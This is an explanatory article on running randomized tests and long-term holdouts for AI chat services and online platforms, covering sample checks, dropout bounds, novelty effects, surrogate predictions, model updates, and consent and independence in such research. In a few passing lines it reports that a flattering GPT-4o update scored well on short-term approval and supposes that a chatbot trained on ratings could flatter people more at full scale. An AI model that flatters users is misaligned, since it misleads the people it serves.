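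### Checks to run before believing the result

The quickest check, the sample-ratio test, shows whether the groups have the sizes that random assignment should have produced. The analyst calculates:

χ² = (observed − expected)² ÷ expected, added up over the groups

SRM Checker's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which accompanied a browser tool for this test, gives the example of a company that intended an even split but got 600 people in one group and 400 in the other. χ² is then 100²/500 + 100²/500 = 40, and a fair assignment would produce a split at least this uneven about once in four billion tests. A split of six people and four gives a χ² of only 0.4, which is unremarkable.

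Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's tests have a sample ratio mismatch, meaning that the group sizes differ from the planned split by more than chance would plausibly explain. Microsoft withholds a test's results if the p-value for this check is below 0.0005, a strict threshold that keeps false alarms rare. In one test, the news site MSN increased the number of rotating items at the top of a page from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. The group sizes didn't match because some people had used the longer version so much that software mistook them for bots and removed them from the data. After Microsoft corrected this, engagement was higher with 16 items than with 12.

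METR's first trial ended with 136 completed tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. If tasks were equally likely to land in either group, a gap that large would occur about 10% of the time, so it gives little reason to worry, although METR assigned 25 early tasks by a different method. Outsiders can't run this check unless they know the intended ratio, which The Washington Post did not disclose for its trial of AI search.

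The next step is to compare how often each group used AI. In a sample of screen recordings, Becker and colleagues found AI use in 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden, or about 6%. Where AI was allowed, developers didn't prompt a model in 16% of tasks. The difference in use was therefore about 78 percentage points, and dividing the 19% slowdown by 0.78 gives roughly 24% for tasks where the rules changed whether developers used AI. This estimate is approximate because the figures leave out AI autocomplete, which developers used on most tasks where they could. METR also allowed search engines, some of which use AI, on every task.

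Dropout needs a separate check, as the AI Mode group in the browser experiment showed. In METR's first trial, developers failed to finish 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it. Developers who finished all their tasks were still 21% slower with AI, so dropout probably didn't cause the result. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the tasks were too hard. METR reviewed these and found no sign that the rules on AI use were the reason.

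Similar dropout rates are reassuring only if people leave both groups for the same reasons. If 10% of the treatment group quits because the AI annoys them and 10% of the control group quits because they miss it, the rates are identical but the remaining groups are not alike. *Lee Bounds in Practice*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, warns that response rates of 32% and 31% would leave serious doubt about the missing two thirds. Analysts should also use pre-trial data to compare the people who remain in each group.

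These counts leave out tasks that people withhold. Researchers can ask participants about withheld tasks, as METR did, or have participants list all their planned work before they learn that some of it must be done without AI. On open-source projects, researchers can also compare the submitted tasks with the developers' other public work.

### Putting bounds on the damage from dropout

When more people or tasks drop out of one group than the other, an analyst can calculate how much the dropout could have changed the result. The standard method, Lee bounds, comes from *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee 2008).

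Suppose a trial assigns 100 coding tasks to each group, and developers finish 95 of those with AI allowed but only 80 of those without it. The finished tasks took an average of 120 minutes with AI and 132 without, so AI seems to save 12 minutes. But about 15 of the 95 tasks probably got finished only because AI was available, and the other group has no finished counterparts to them. To make the groups comparable, the analyst has to remove these tasks from the fuller group:

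share to remove = (0.95 − 0.80) ÷ 0.95 = 15.8%

Nobody knows which 15 tasks they are, so the analyst tries both extremes. If they are the longest, with an average of 280 minutes, the remaining 80 average (95 × 120 − 15 × 280) ÷ 80 = 90 minutes, and AI saves 42 minutes. If they are the shortest, with an average of 40 minutes, the remaining 80 average 135 minutes, and AI adds 3 minutes. The effect lies between saving 42 minutes and adding 3, before allowing for chance.

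The two extremes are rarely equally plausible. Developers who must work without AI are more likely to abandon long tasks than short ones, so the true effect is probably closer to the 42-minute saving. Development Impact recommends this kind of reasoning when the bounds include both positive and negative effects.

The method assumes that the AI affects completion in only one direction. If AI helps developers finish some tasks but leads them to abandon others they would have finished alone, the remaining 80 tasks may not match those in the control group. The result also applies only to tasks that developers would finish either way, so it excludes the time AI saves on tasks that would otherwise never get done, which may be where AI is most valuable.

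Lee used the method to study Job Corps, an American job-training program, because researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs. Four years after assignment, the data ruled out wage effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. An older method, which fills in every missing wage with the highest or lowest plausible value, could only place the effect between −75% and 80%.

Lee bounds are much less useful for rare harms. Suppose the chat service assigns 1,000 people to each group in its memory test, and 950 people with memory and 800 without it answer the questionnaire. In each group, about 5% of those who answer are emotionally dependent on the chatbot (48 and 40 people). The analyst must remove 150 of the 950. If all 48 dependent people are among those removed, the rate with memory falls to zero. If none are, it rises to 48 ÷ 800, or 6%. Memory could then have reduced dependence by 5 percentage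 points or increased it by 1, so the company can't rule out an increase of half a point. Surveying ten times as many people would not narrow these bounds if the same shares responded, so the company would have to persuade more of the control group to answer.

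## Long-running holdouts and models that change during the test

Keeping a control group intact gets harder the longer a test runs, but a short test can produce a wrong result even if nobody drops out or cheats. People try a new feature because it is new and then lose interest, which experimenters call a novelty effect. Other features take weeks to learn, so their benefits grow. Over months, users may form habits, come to depend on a chatbot or lose skills they no longer practice. If an assistant saves a programmer time at first but makes unassisted work slower every month, its effect on total output could be positive after two weeks and negative after a year.

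*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's msn.com homepage that replaced a button for the Outlook.com email site with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people who were used to reaching Outlook.com kept clicking in confusion until they learned what the button now did. Microsoft ended the test early.

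In a short test, a change in timing can also look like a gain. In *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) followed Google display-ad campaigns for four weeks after they ended. In 58% of campaigns, the ads kept adding visits to the advertiser's site. In 32%, part of the earlier increase disappeared, which suggests the ads had brought forward visits people would have made anyway.

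### How often a longer test changes the decision

Outright reversals of short-term results seem to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 26 experts at a workshop, who came from 15 online platforms and four universities, did not consider reversals a common problem. Netflix reviewed 200 of its tests and found that in 95% of them, the two-week result would have led to the same launch decision as the two-month result.

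The exceptions often involve low-quality content that people click on. For a random group of users, Facebook stopped ranking posts by some quality signals, including one that detected clickbait. After a month, that group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the holdout's. Flattering chatbots may be another exception, since the GPT-4o update also did well on short-term approval.

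The Netflix figure is weak evidence about harms from AI. Two months is too short for many skills to decay, and the platforms at the workshop were mostly trying to predict engagement and revenue. Sigerson and colleagues also point out that companies usually stop a test early when its effect is very large, so long-running tests are not typical.

Even when the direction stays the same, the size can change a lot. Workshop participants estimated that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half of its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If an effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, as Google found for changes to its ads, then:

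share of the long-run effect reached by time t = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the time the effect takes to reach half its final size. If h is four weeks, a two-week test measures 29% of the long-run effect, and the chat service's 12-week memory test measures 88%. If emotional dependence develops more slowly, with an h of 26 weeks, the 12-week test measures only 27%. A company that sets a margin of half a point for dependence could then approve a feature that eventually adds nearly two points.

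Short tests also overrepresent frequent users. Someone who opens the service once a month may not appear in a two-week test, and may respond to the feature differently from someone who uses it every day.

### Four tests that ran for months or years

From June 2014 to April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora varied the number of ads its listeners heard. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyzed almost 35 million listeners in nine groups with different ad schedules and a large control group with the usual schedule. At first, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end the reduction was 0.07%, and it had stabilized only after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two would have underestimated the effect by a factor of about three.

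A short test of how long people listened on the days they used Pandora would have missed even more, because shorter listening on those days accounted for only 18% of the eventual decline. Another 42% came from people listening on fewer days, and 40% from people who stopped listening altogether. The right test length also depends on the outcome being measured. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora test with more than seven million users, in which effects on listening took more than a year to stabilize but effects on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

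Google tested whether people learn to ignore search ads, an effect it calls ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that people's willingness to click changed with the quality of the ads they had seen. Their studies typically lasted about three months. Short tests could miss this change and suggest that more ads mean more revenue. The effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years. The researchers report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

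Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group of users, who made up 0.5% of the total in 2022. It assigns people when they sign up, so members of this group have never seen the normal number of ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53,083 users with and without ads and found no significant difference between the two groups in how much they valued Facebook. They asked users whether they would leave Facebook for a month in return for a certain payment, and carried out a random 2% of the choices to encourage honest answers.

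In the 2024 working paper, which included 83 more people, the median user without ads wanted $31.95 to leave Facebook for a month, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so using time as a measure of value would have led to a different conclusion. The experiment compared people who had either seen ads or not seen them since joining, whereas a two-week test that removed ads would have measured people's reaction to a sudden change.

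The survey reached only current users, so it would miss harm to anyone who had left because of ads. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the study.

When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking to its home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a feed in reverse chronological order. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues used this holdout in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' tweets between April and August 2020. In six of seven countries, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Canada, the increases were 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. But they found no significant association between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians, whose audiences may overlap.

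A new two-week test could also have measured reach, but people in its control group would already have been accustomed to the ranked feed, which might have influenced which accounts they followed. The old holdout had been set up years before anyone asked this question, so researchers had a group that had never used the ranked feed. However, control users saw tweets that treatment users had shared, which probably made the measured effects too small.

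### Separating novelty from learning

If the effect of memory falls from 4 percentage points in week 1 to 3 points in week 12, novelty may be wearing off, but something else may have changed at the same time. The chat service can find out by adding a group that first gets memory in week 12. These invented results show the share of each group that finished what they came to do:

| Group | Week 1 | Week 12 |
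|---|---|---|
| Memory from week 1 | 64% | 63% |
| Memory from week 12 | 60% | 61% |
| No memory | 60% | 60% |

In week 12, memory adds only 1 point for people who have just received it, perhaps because the company has switched to a model that makes less use of stored facts. Long-exposed users do 2 points better than newly exposed ones, so experience has increased the benefit. In general:

total effect = (newly exposed − never exposed) + (long-exposed − newly exposed)

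The first part, 1 point here, is the immediate effect, including any novelty effect. The second part, 2 points, is the effect of past exposure. Both exposed groups use the same version in the same week, so a change of model or season alone does not create a difference between them.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose a simpler method that needs only the usual two groups. It measures how the gap between treatment and control changes over time and treats that change as the effect of users' learning. They recommend it as a first check because it has more statistical power. In the example, however, the result would be 3 − 4 = −1 point, which would look like users losing interest when in fact the model had become worse at using memory.

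Google's search ads team repeated the comparison every day. One group saw the new ads for months. A second group saw the new ads for just one day, and the team drew a new one each day from a large pool of people who normally saw the old ads. The difference between the groups showed learning as it happened. The team also used a "post-period" after the test, when everyone received the same ads, so any remaining difference between the original groups came from their earlier exposure.

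In a test of a memory feature, the newly exposed group should receive the facts the software has been silently storing about them. Otherwise the comparison mixes what users have learned with what the chatbot has stored about them. The company's comparison should also include people who have left the service.

A fourth group, which has the AI until week 12 and then loses it, can reveal dependence or lost skills. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define the skilling effect as the difference between this group and people who never had the AI. They propose staggering both the start and the end of access, with some people always having the AI and others never having it. Of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes with repeated use.

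### Predicting long-run outcomes from early ones

A company that can't wait a year can try to predict the result. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a surrogate index, which combines several early measurements into one prediction of a later outcome. The analyst starts with historical data on people whose long-run outcomes are already known and estimates:

index(s, x) = average long-run outcome Y among people with early outcomes s and characteristics x

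The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in a new, short experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studied subscription discounts. Its early outcomes included how much content people consumed and how much they paid, and its long-run outcomes were retention and revenue.

This prediction requires assumptions beyond random assignment. The key one, surrogacy, is that once we know someone's early outcomes and characteristics, knowing whether they received the treatment does not help predict their long-run outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also lists comparability, which requires early and later outcomes to be related in the same way in the historical data and the new experiment.

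AI could easily violate both. Suppose that in the chat service's old data, the share of users who are emotionally dependent after a year is 2% plus half a percentage point for each weekly hour of use. Without memory, people use the service for 4 hours a week, so the index predicts 4% dependence. Memory saves them from repeating themselves, so use falls to 3.8 hours and the predicted dependence falls to 3.9%. But if conversations with a chatbot that remembers are more intimate, each hour might add 0.7 points instead of 0.5. The true figure would then be 2 + 0.7 × 3.8, or about 4.7%, and the company would have predicted a decrease when the feature caused an increase.

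Adding measures of intimacy to the index would help, but only if the historical data include enough intimate conversations. Selection can also bias the index. If lonely people both use the service more and are more prone to dependence, the index exaggerates the effect of an extra hour of use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can even produce a "surrogate paradox", in which early engagement rises and long-run retention falls.

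A permanent feature is also hard to evaluate with a short test because it keeps affecting people after the test ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) extends the method by using each period's outcomes to predict the next period's. This still requires the outcomes measured in each period to capture everything about past exposure that affects later outcomes.

The workshop's experts often preferred a simpler method, which was to use the early effect on the same outcome, such as two-week retention as a guide to six-month retention. They found this hard to improve on. When they did use an index, they preferred to build it from past experiments instead of historical correlations, but most organizations had too few long experiments to do so. Even with only a few long tests, a company can still check its predictions.

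Developers can also spoil a good predictor by optimizing for it. One participant gave the example of a company that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it had before.

### When the model changes during the test

A 12-week test of ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 could have included three versions of GPT-4o, one of which OpenAI withdrew. Suppose the chat service changes its model after week 8 of the memory test. If memory raises satisfaction by 3 points with the old model and lowers it by 3 points with the new one, the average effect over the test is (8 × 3 − 4 × 3) ÷ 12 = 1 point. This average describes the mix of models served during the test, so it would be a poor reason to launch memory with the new model.

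The company can limit how much a model change distorts the test by changing the model for both groups at the same time and recording which version produced each answer. It can then estimate the effect separately before and after the change. The later estimate still reflects habits that people formed with the old model, so it may differ from the effect on someone who starts with the new one.

For tests of the models themselves, there are three main options:

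| Option | What it estimates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze both versions | The effect of one model compared with another over the whole test | The developer may have replaced both by the time it has a result |
| Start a holdout for each release | What each release changes | The developer has to serve many versions at once |
| Keep one permanent holdout | The combined effect of everything launched since the holdout began | The result doesn't show which release was responsible |

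Freezing the model gives the clearest answer, but engineers must also avoid revising its instructions or replacing its search tool, since either would change the treatment. They may still have to fix security flaws, and should make the same fix in both groups.

Overlapping holdouts suit companies that release updates often. With one release a month and a six-month holdout of 1% of users for each, six groups totaling 6% of users would be on older versions at any time. This works well for separate features, because users can miss one feature and still get the rest. It is harder with whole models, because someone who stays on version 1 misses version 2 and then version 3. The comparison soon covers both updates, unless the company also keeps a treatment group on version 2.

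A permanent holdout can detect harms that build up across releases, such as the chat service's 2-point rise in dependence over five launches. But the holdout's version of the product becomes more outdated every year, which gives its members more reason to use a rival. The experiment can also change the treatment. Twitter used differences between its two groups to improve the ranked feed, so Huszár and colleagues could not treat the feed as one fixed product.

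A large developer could combine a small permanent holdout with a shorter one for each major release. If the total effect measured with the permanent holdout is much larger than the sum of the effects measured with the shorter ones, the releases may interact, or their effects may take longer to appear than the shorter tests allow.

### Putting bounds on an update that nobody has tested

When a full trial of every update would take too long, data from an old trial may still provide some evidence about the new version. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) use a trial that did not include an update to calculate the best and worst effects the update could have. Their main example is hospital software that alerts doctors when a patient's risk score passes a threshold.

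Suppose a trial randomly assigns some hospitals to use no alerts and others to use software that alerts doctors to scores above 70. For every 1,000 patients, the invented results are:

| Risk score | Patients | Survivors without an alert | Survivors with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 800 | 765 | Not observed |
| 60 to 70 | 100 | 90 | Not observed |
| 70 to 80 | 50 | 40 | 42 |
| Above 80 | 50 | 30 | 38 |

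With the tested software, 765 + 90 + 42 + 38 = 935 of every 1,000 patients survive. An update alerts doctors only to scores above 80, and a larger share of its alerts are correct. Patients with lower scores get no alert, so the trial shows that 765 + 90 + 40 = 895 of them would survive. Of the 50 patients with scores above 80, at least 38 should survive, because doctors have more reason to trust the new alerts, and at most all 50 will, so the total is between 933 and 945. The hospital can't be sure that the update is better, but apart from chance error, it can rule out more than two additional deaths per 1,000 patients.

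Suppose a different update is as accurate as the tested software but alerts doctors to every score above 60. Doctors in the trial received no alerts for patients who scored between 60 and 70, so anywhere from none to all of those 100 patients could survive under the update. The total number of survivors could therefore be anywhere from 845 to 945, a range too wide to be useful.

The method assumes that, for the same patient and alert, a better-performing version never leads to a worse outcome. It also assumes that doctors who receive no alert behave as they would without the software. If the trial includes two versions, researchers can look for violations by comparing patients for whom both versions gave the same output. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several versions that differ in their outputs, which also leaves fewer cases like the 60-to-70 group.

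Accuracy alone is a poor substitute for such a calculation. In Chen and Oberst's simulation, one update predicted disease correctly for 62.5% of patients and another for 47.5%, but about 48% of patients survived with the first and 71% with the second. The more accurate update sent many of its alerts about patients who gained little from them, as might happen if doctors were already watching the most obvious cases.

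The approach is less useful for a chatbot that writes a new answer each time, because the old trial will rarely contain the same answer to the same person, so the bounds would cover nearly every possible result. The approach could help with specific decisions, such as when to retrieve a memory or show a crisis helpline, if the rest of the system stays the same.

### When a learning system gets too little data

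Some systems learn from their users during the test, which creates a problem even if engineers never release an update. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define adaptation bias as the difference between the effect an experiment measures and the effect of a full launch after the system and its users have adapted. A new recommendation algorithm tested on 1% of users may learn mostly from the other 99%, whose choices reflect the old algorithm. Content creators also have little reason to adapt to an algorithm that so few people use.

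Suppose a chatbot adjusts its answers based on users' feedback. The old version satisfies 62% of users. The new version would satisfy 66% if it learned from everyone, but only 61% when it learns from a 1% test group. The test shows a 1-point loss, although a full launch would produce a 4-point gain.

Zheng and Zhao of the gaming platform Roblox report that a new thumbnail design had no significant effect in tests before each of two launches but a positive effect in analyses afterward. Changes to ranking algorithms also appeared more beneficial after launch. The researchers give no figures for these gains and present them only as signs of adaptation bias. Comparisons after a launch may also reflect other changes on the platform.

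The bias can hide harm as well as benefit. A chatbot that learns from user ratings to flatter people might flatter them only slightly after a test on 1% of users, but much more once it has everyone's ratings. It could therefore pass a guardrail test at the smaller scale.

One remedy is to give the old and new versions user groups of equal size and train each version only on data from its own group. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can be very expensive, and both versions still learn from less data than they would after a launch. Zheng and Zhao also suggest expanding the test in steps, including a stage with half of all users in each group, to see whether the effect grows. For a feature that might be harmful, each step should depend on the previous step's results, because a test on half of the chat service's users would expose 50 million people.

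## Who may be held out, and who should run the test

In a holdout, the treatment group is exposed to any harm a feature does, and the control group misses any benefit. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company withholds. Delaying a new feature, removing a product people rely on and switching off a safeguard are all holdouts, but they need different justifications.

Medical ethicists usually justify random assignment by equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which group will be better off. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) point out in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that many ethicists would reject a trial that assigned people to a treatment known to be worse than the care available outside it.

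### Delaying a feature

The chat service's memory test delays a new feature, so the control group loses nothing it had. There is equipoise because the company doesn't know whether memory's benefits outweigh any dependence it causes. If memory passes every guardrail after 12 weeks, that equipoise may have ended, and the company needs a new reason to withhold memory for another year, such as uncertainty about slower harms. A permanent holdout needs such a reason for as long as it lasts.

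*Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* cites another objection, from the researcher Stéphane Baele, that random assignment treats equal people unequally. But companies often release features to some customers first anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as starting with one country or with the customers who pay most.

Defenders of experiments also reply that launching to everyone is itself an experiment. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) describes every change to Facebook as an A/B test "in which one arm is never run". Suppose memory makes 1% of users emotionally dependent. Launching it to all 100 million users would harm a million people, and the company might never find out. Giving it to a random half would harm 500,000 and reveal the problem. This is a good argument when the company could defensibly give either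 version to everybody, but it doesn't justify testing a version that nobody would launch except to study its harm.

### Removing a product or a safeguard

Taking a chatbot away from existing users can reveal dependence that a delayed launch can't. But the argument about launches doesn't apply, because the company wasn't otherwise going to take the chatbot away. Some users will be halfway through a project, others confide in it every night, and the test is meant to find the people who would suffer most. A company should ask for consent first and restore access to anyone who wants it back. The researchers who paid people to leave Facebook had consent, but missed the users who were most attached to it.

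Safeguards are the hardest case. Suppose the chat service displays a crisis helpline whenever a user mentions suicide. Nobody may know whether the message helps, and it could make some people feel dismissed and stop confiding in anyone, which is a reason to test it. But if the message prevents even a few deaths, switching it off does irreversible harm, and a person in crisis can't meaningfully consent to that risk. Uncertainty about the average effect doesn't justify a holdout when withholding a message that helps would be so much worse than showing one that doesn't.

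The company can learn a good deal without switching anything off. It could compare two versions of the message, or give a new safeguard to a random half of users while the others keep the protection they already had. For safeguards that protect outsiders, users' consent is not enough, because the victims of a weapon that a chatbot helped somebody build never agreed to take part in a trial.

### Facebook's emotional-contagion study

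For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether friends' emotions influenced what they wrote. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. One hid some posts containing positive words, and the other hid some containing negative words. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. The control groups lost a similar share of posts, chosen without regard to emotion.

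When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. These effects were at most 0.02 standard deviations, and writing slightly fewer positive words doesn't show that anyone felt worse.

The study still caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on digital research, critics complained mainly that participants had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The researchers had written that accepting Facebook's data policy counted as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked at the time, had decided that its review board had no role because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

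In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US policy that protects research subjects. But he was concerned that the company may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. An AI developer that tests its own product without federal money is generally in the same legal position.

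Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* reports that several companies ended their experiments with academics in response to the backlash against Facebook's test. Facebook would probably have avoided criticism if it hadn't published the results, so the outcry gave companies a reason to keep theirs private.

### Whether people object to being tested

Meyer and colleagues asked 5,873 people, in 16 studies, to judge decisions such as a hospital director's plan to reduce infections. Some read that the director would print safety precautions on doctors' badges, others that the director would put them on posters, and others that the director would randomly assign patients to one or the other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35, and the experiment 2.74. In the four studies whose comments the researchers coded, 18% of people who read about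 an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy, which was also imposed without consent.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that much of this occurs because people who object to either policy also object to an experiment that includes it. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a random choice between a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert is objectionable to 60%. The retirement-savings scenario fits this explanation. About 19% of people objected to each policy and 37% to the experiment, close to the 39% expected if no one objected to both policies. When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalyzed seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 on average, no worse than the estimated 3.44 for each person's less-preferred policy.

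They think the hospital result arose instead because only the experiment's description reveals that the director is forgoing a second measure that could save lives. But Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, maintain that people can object to an experiment while approving of both policies in it, so arithmetic may not explain everything. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes a later team that reproduced the effect when it copied one of the original studies exactly, but not when it varied the wording and questions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the team changed too many details at once to show why the effect disappeared.

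People may also disapprove of an experiment in a survey but still choose it when their decision has real consequences. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) asked Germans about ways to encourage low-income households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% considered an experiment the most moral option. But when other participants made a choice that could determine how the program treated 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. Some of them could earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good evidence.

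Users may therefore accept a test if the developer explains the uncertainty to them. Rethinking Clinical Trials, summarizing a talk by Meyer, suggests telling patients "we don't know if A or B is better" and asking for their help.

### Consent, minors and private records

The form of consent should depend on what the test does. If the test only delays memory for 12 weeks, a clear notice and a way to opt out may be enough. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends informed consent for sensitive or potentially deceptive experiments, or an explanation afterward if telling people beforehand would spoil the result. Reviewers sometimes waive consent when researchers see only totals, as they did for the Covid-19 advertising experiment in *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*. Limiting researchers to totals protects participants'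 privacy, but it doesn't mean participants agreed to the treatment.

Linking accounts to health or school records needs explicit consent, because the combined file could connect a person's most private conversations to a diagnosis or a failed exam. NORC's *2020 Election Research Project* reports that, for the election studies described below, the research organization obtained consent to combine participants' surveys with their Facebook and Instagram logs, device tracking, voting data and campaign donations.

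Researchers should ask for this consent before random assignment, so that the AI can't influence who agrees. They will still lose most of the sample. If only 5% of users consented, the year-long holdout of 9 million people would shrink to 450,000, and the smallest change in suicides it could detect would rise from 8% to about 36%.

A company can reduce the privacy risk by never receiving the records. An independent body could send a health registry a list of participants, each labeled only "group 1" or "group 2", and the registry could return the number of emergency visits in each group. The registry would still learn who uses the chatbot, and a count of one in a small town could identify someone.

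Teenagers may be the users most at risk, so leaving them out of every trial leaves the most important effects unmeasured. Researchers normally need a parent's permission and should also get the teenager's agreement. But asking a parent may reveal that a teenager discusses private problems with a chatbot, and the families who agree may be the ones who already supervise its use. One cautious approach is to test a feature on adults first, then run a second test with teenagers, using only a version that passed and setting tighter limits on harm. The second test is still necessary because adults' results may not predict teenagers'.

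### When to stop

A company that sees harm during a test should end it, but checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. When there is no true effect, five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold produce at least one significant result in about 14% of tests. Lowering the threshold to about 1.6% at each check brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5%.

The company should set these thresholds before the test starts, and they can differ for benefits and harms. Weaker evidence should be enough to stop for harm, because a false alarm about suicidal crises delays a feature, while a missed harm may lead to deaths. Drug trials often give the interim results to an independent committee and keep them from the people running the trial. A developer could do the same, so that a product team can't end a test when the results happen to look good.

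The committee might also end a holdout early because the AI is clearly helping. That is fair to the control group, but tests stopped when the measured benefit is high tend to exaggerate it, and they end before slow harms appear.

### "Independence by permission"

People may not believe even an ethical test if the developer chooses the outcomes, holds the data and decides what to publish. In the best-known attempt to solve this problem, Facebook (2020) announced a partnership in August 2020 to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during that year's US election. Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers. The trials included the six-week Facebook deactivation study. Another, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925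 Instagram users for six weeks, and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

Meta emphasized in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it hadn't paid the outside researchers and that they had full independence. The project's official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, followed more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not consider it a model for future work.

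Wagner explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta paid for the research, could refuse requests on legal or privacy grounds, and did not let the academics invent changes to the feed. The academics had the final say on design and interpretation but never held the raw data on individual users. Researchers often get such data by working part-time for the company, as two of the economists who studied Facebook's ads did, but this team had ruled out accepting pay from Meta.

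Meta also influenced what the public learned first. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed and deactivation experiments before the other papers, and had told Wagner that these experiments were the least likely to find large effects. They may have had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyze. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had held anything back. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was refused. After a journal had accepted its paper, the team heard that it could have used some network data.

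### The dispute over the 2020 feed

One of the experiments gave some Facebook users a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and compared them with users of the ordinary algorithmic feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, partly to reduce the visibility of such sources. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

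The random assignment was still sound, so the result is a fair comparison with the feed as it was that autumn, but it may not hold for the feed at other times. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop from November 3 onward and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm's advantage would have been roughly 32% instead of 40.9%. This estimate is rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop.

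Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the original researchers' reply. They said that their conclusions stood, that their paper had already warned that a different algorithm might give different results, and that readers should not apply the findings to other periods. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the changes. Wagner said that Facebook had disclosed them publicly but that the research team had not discussed them widely.

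An AI developer changes its models far more often than every four years, so outside researchers would need a dated log of every change to the product either group uses. They would also need their own funding, access to the underlying data and control over which results to finish first, which Wagner lists as conditions for independence.

### What the law lets outsiders see

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines. They can use it to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or elections, and to judge whether a company's countermeasures are adequate. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is publicly accessible on the service.

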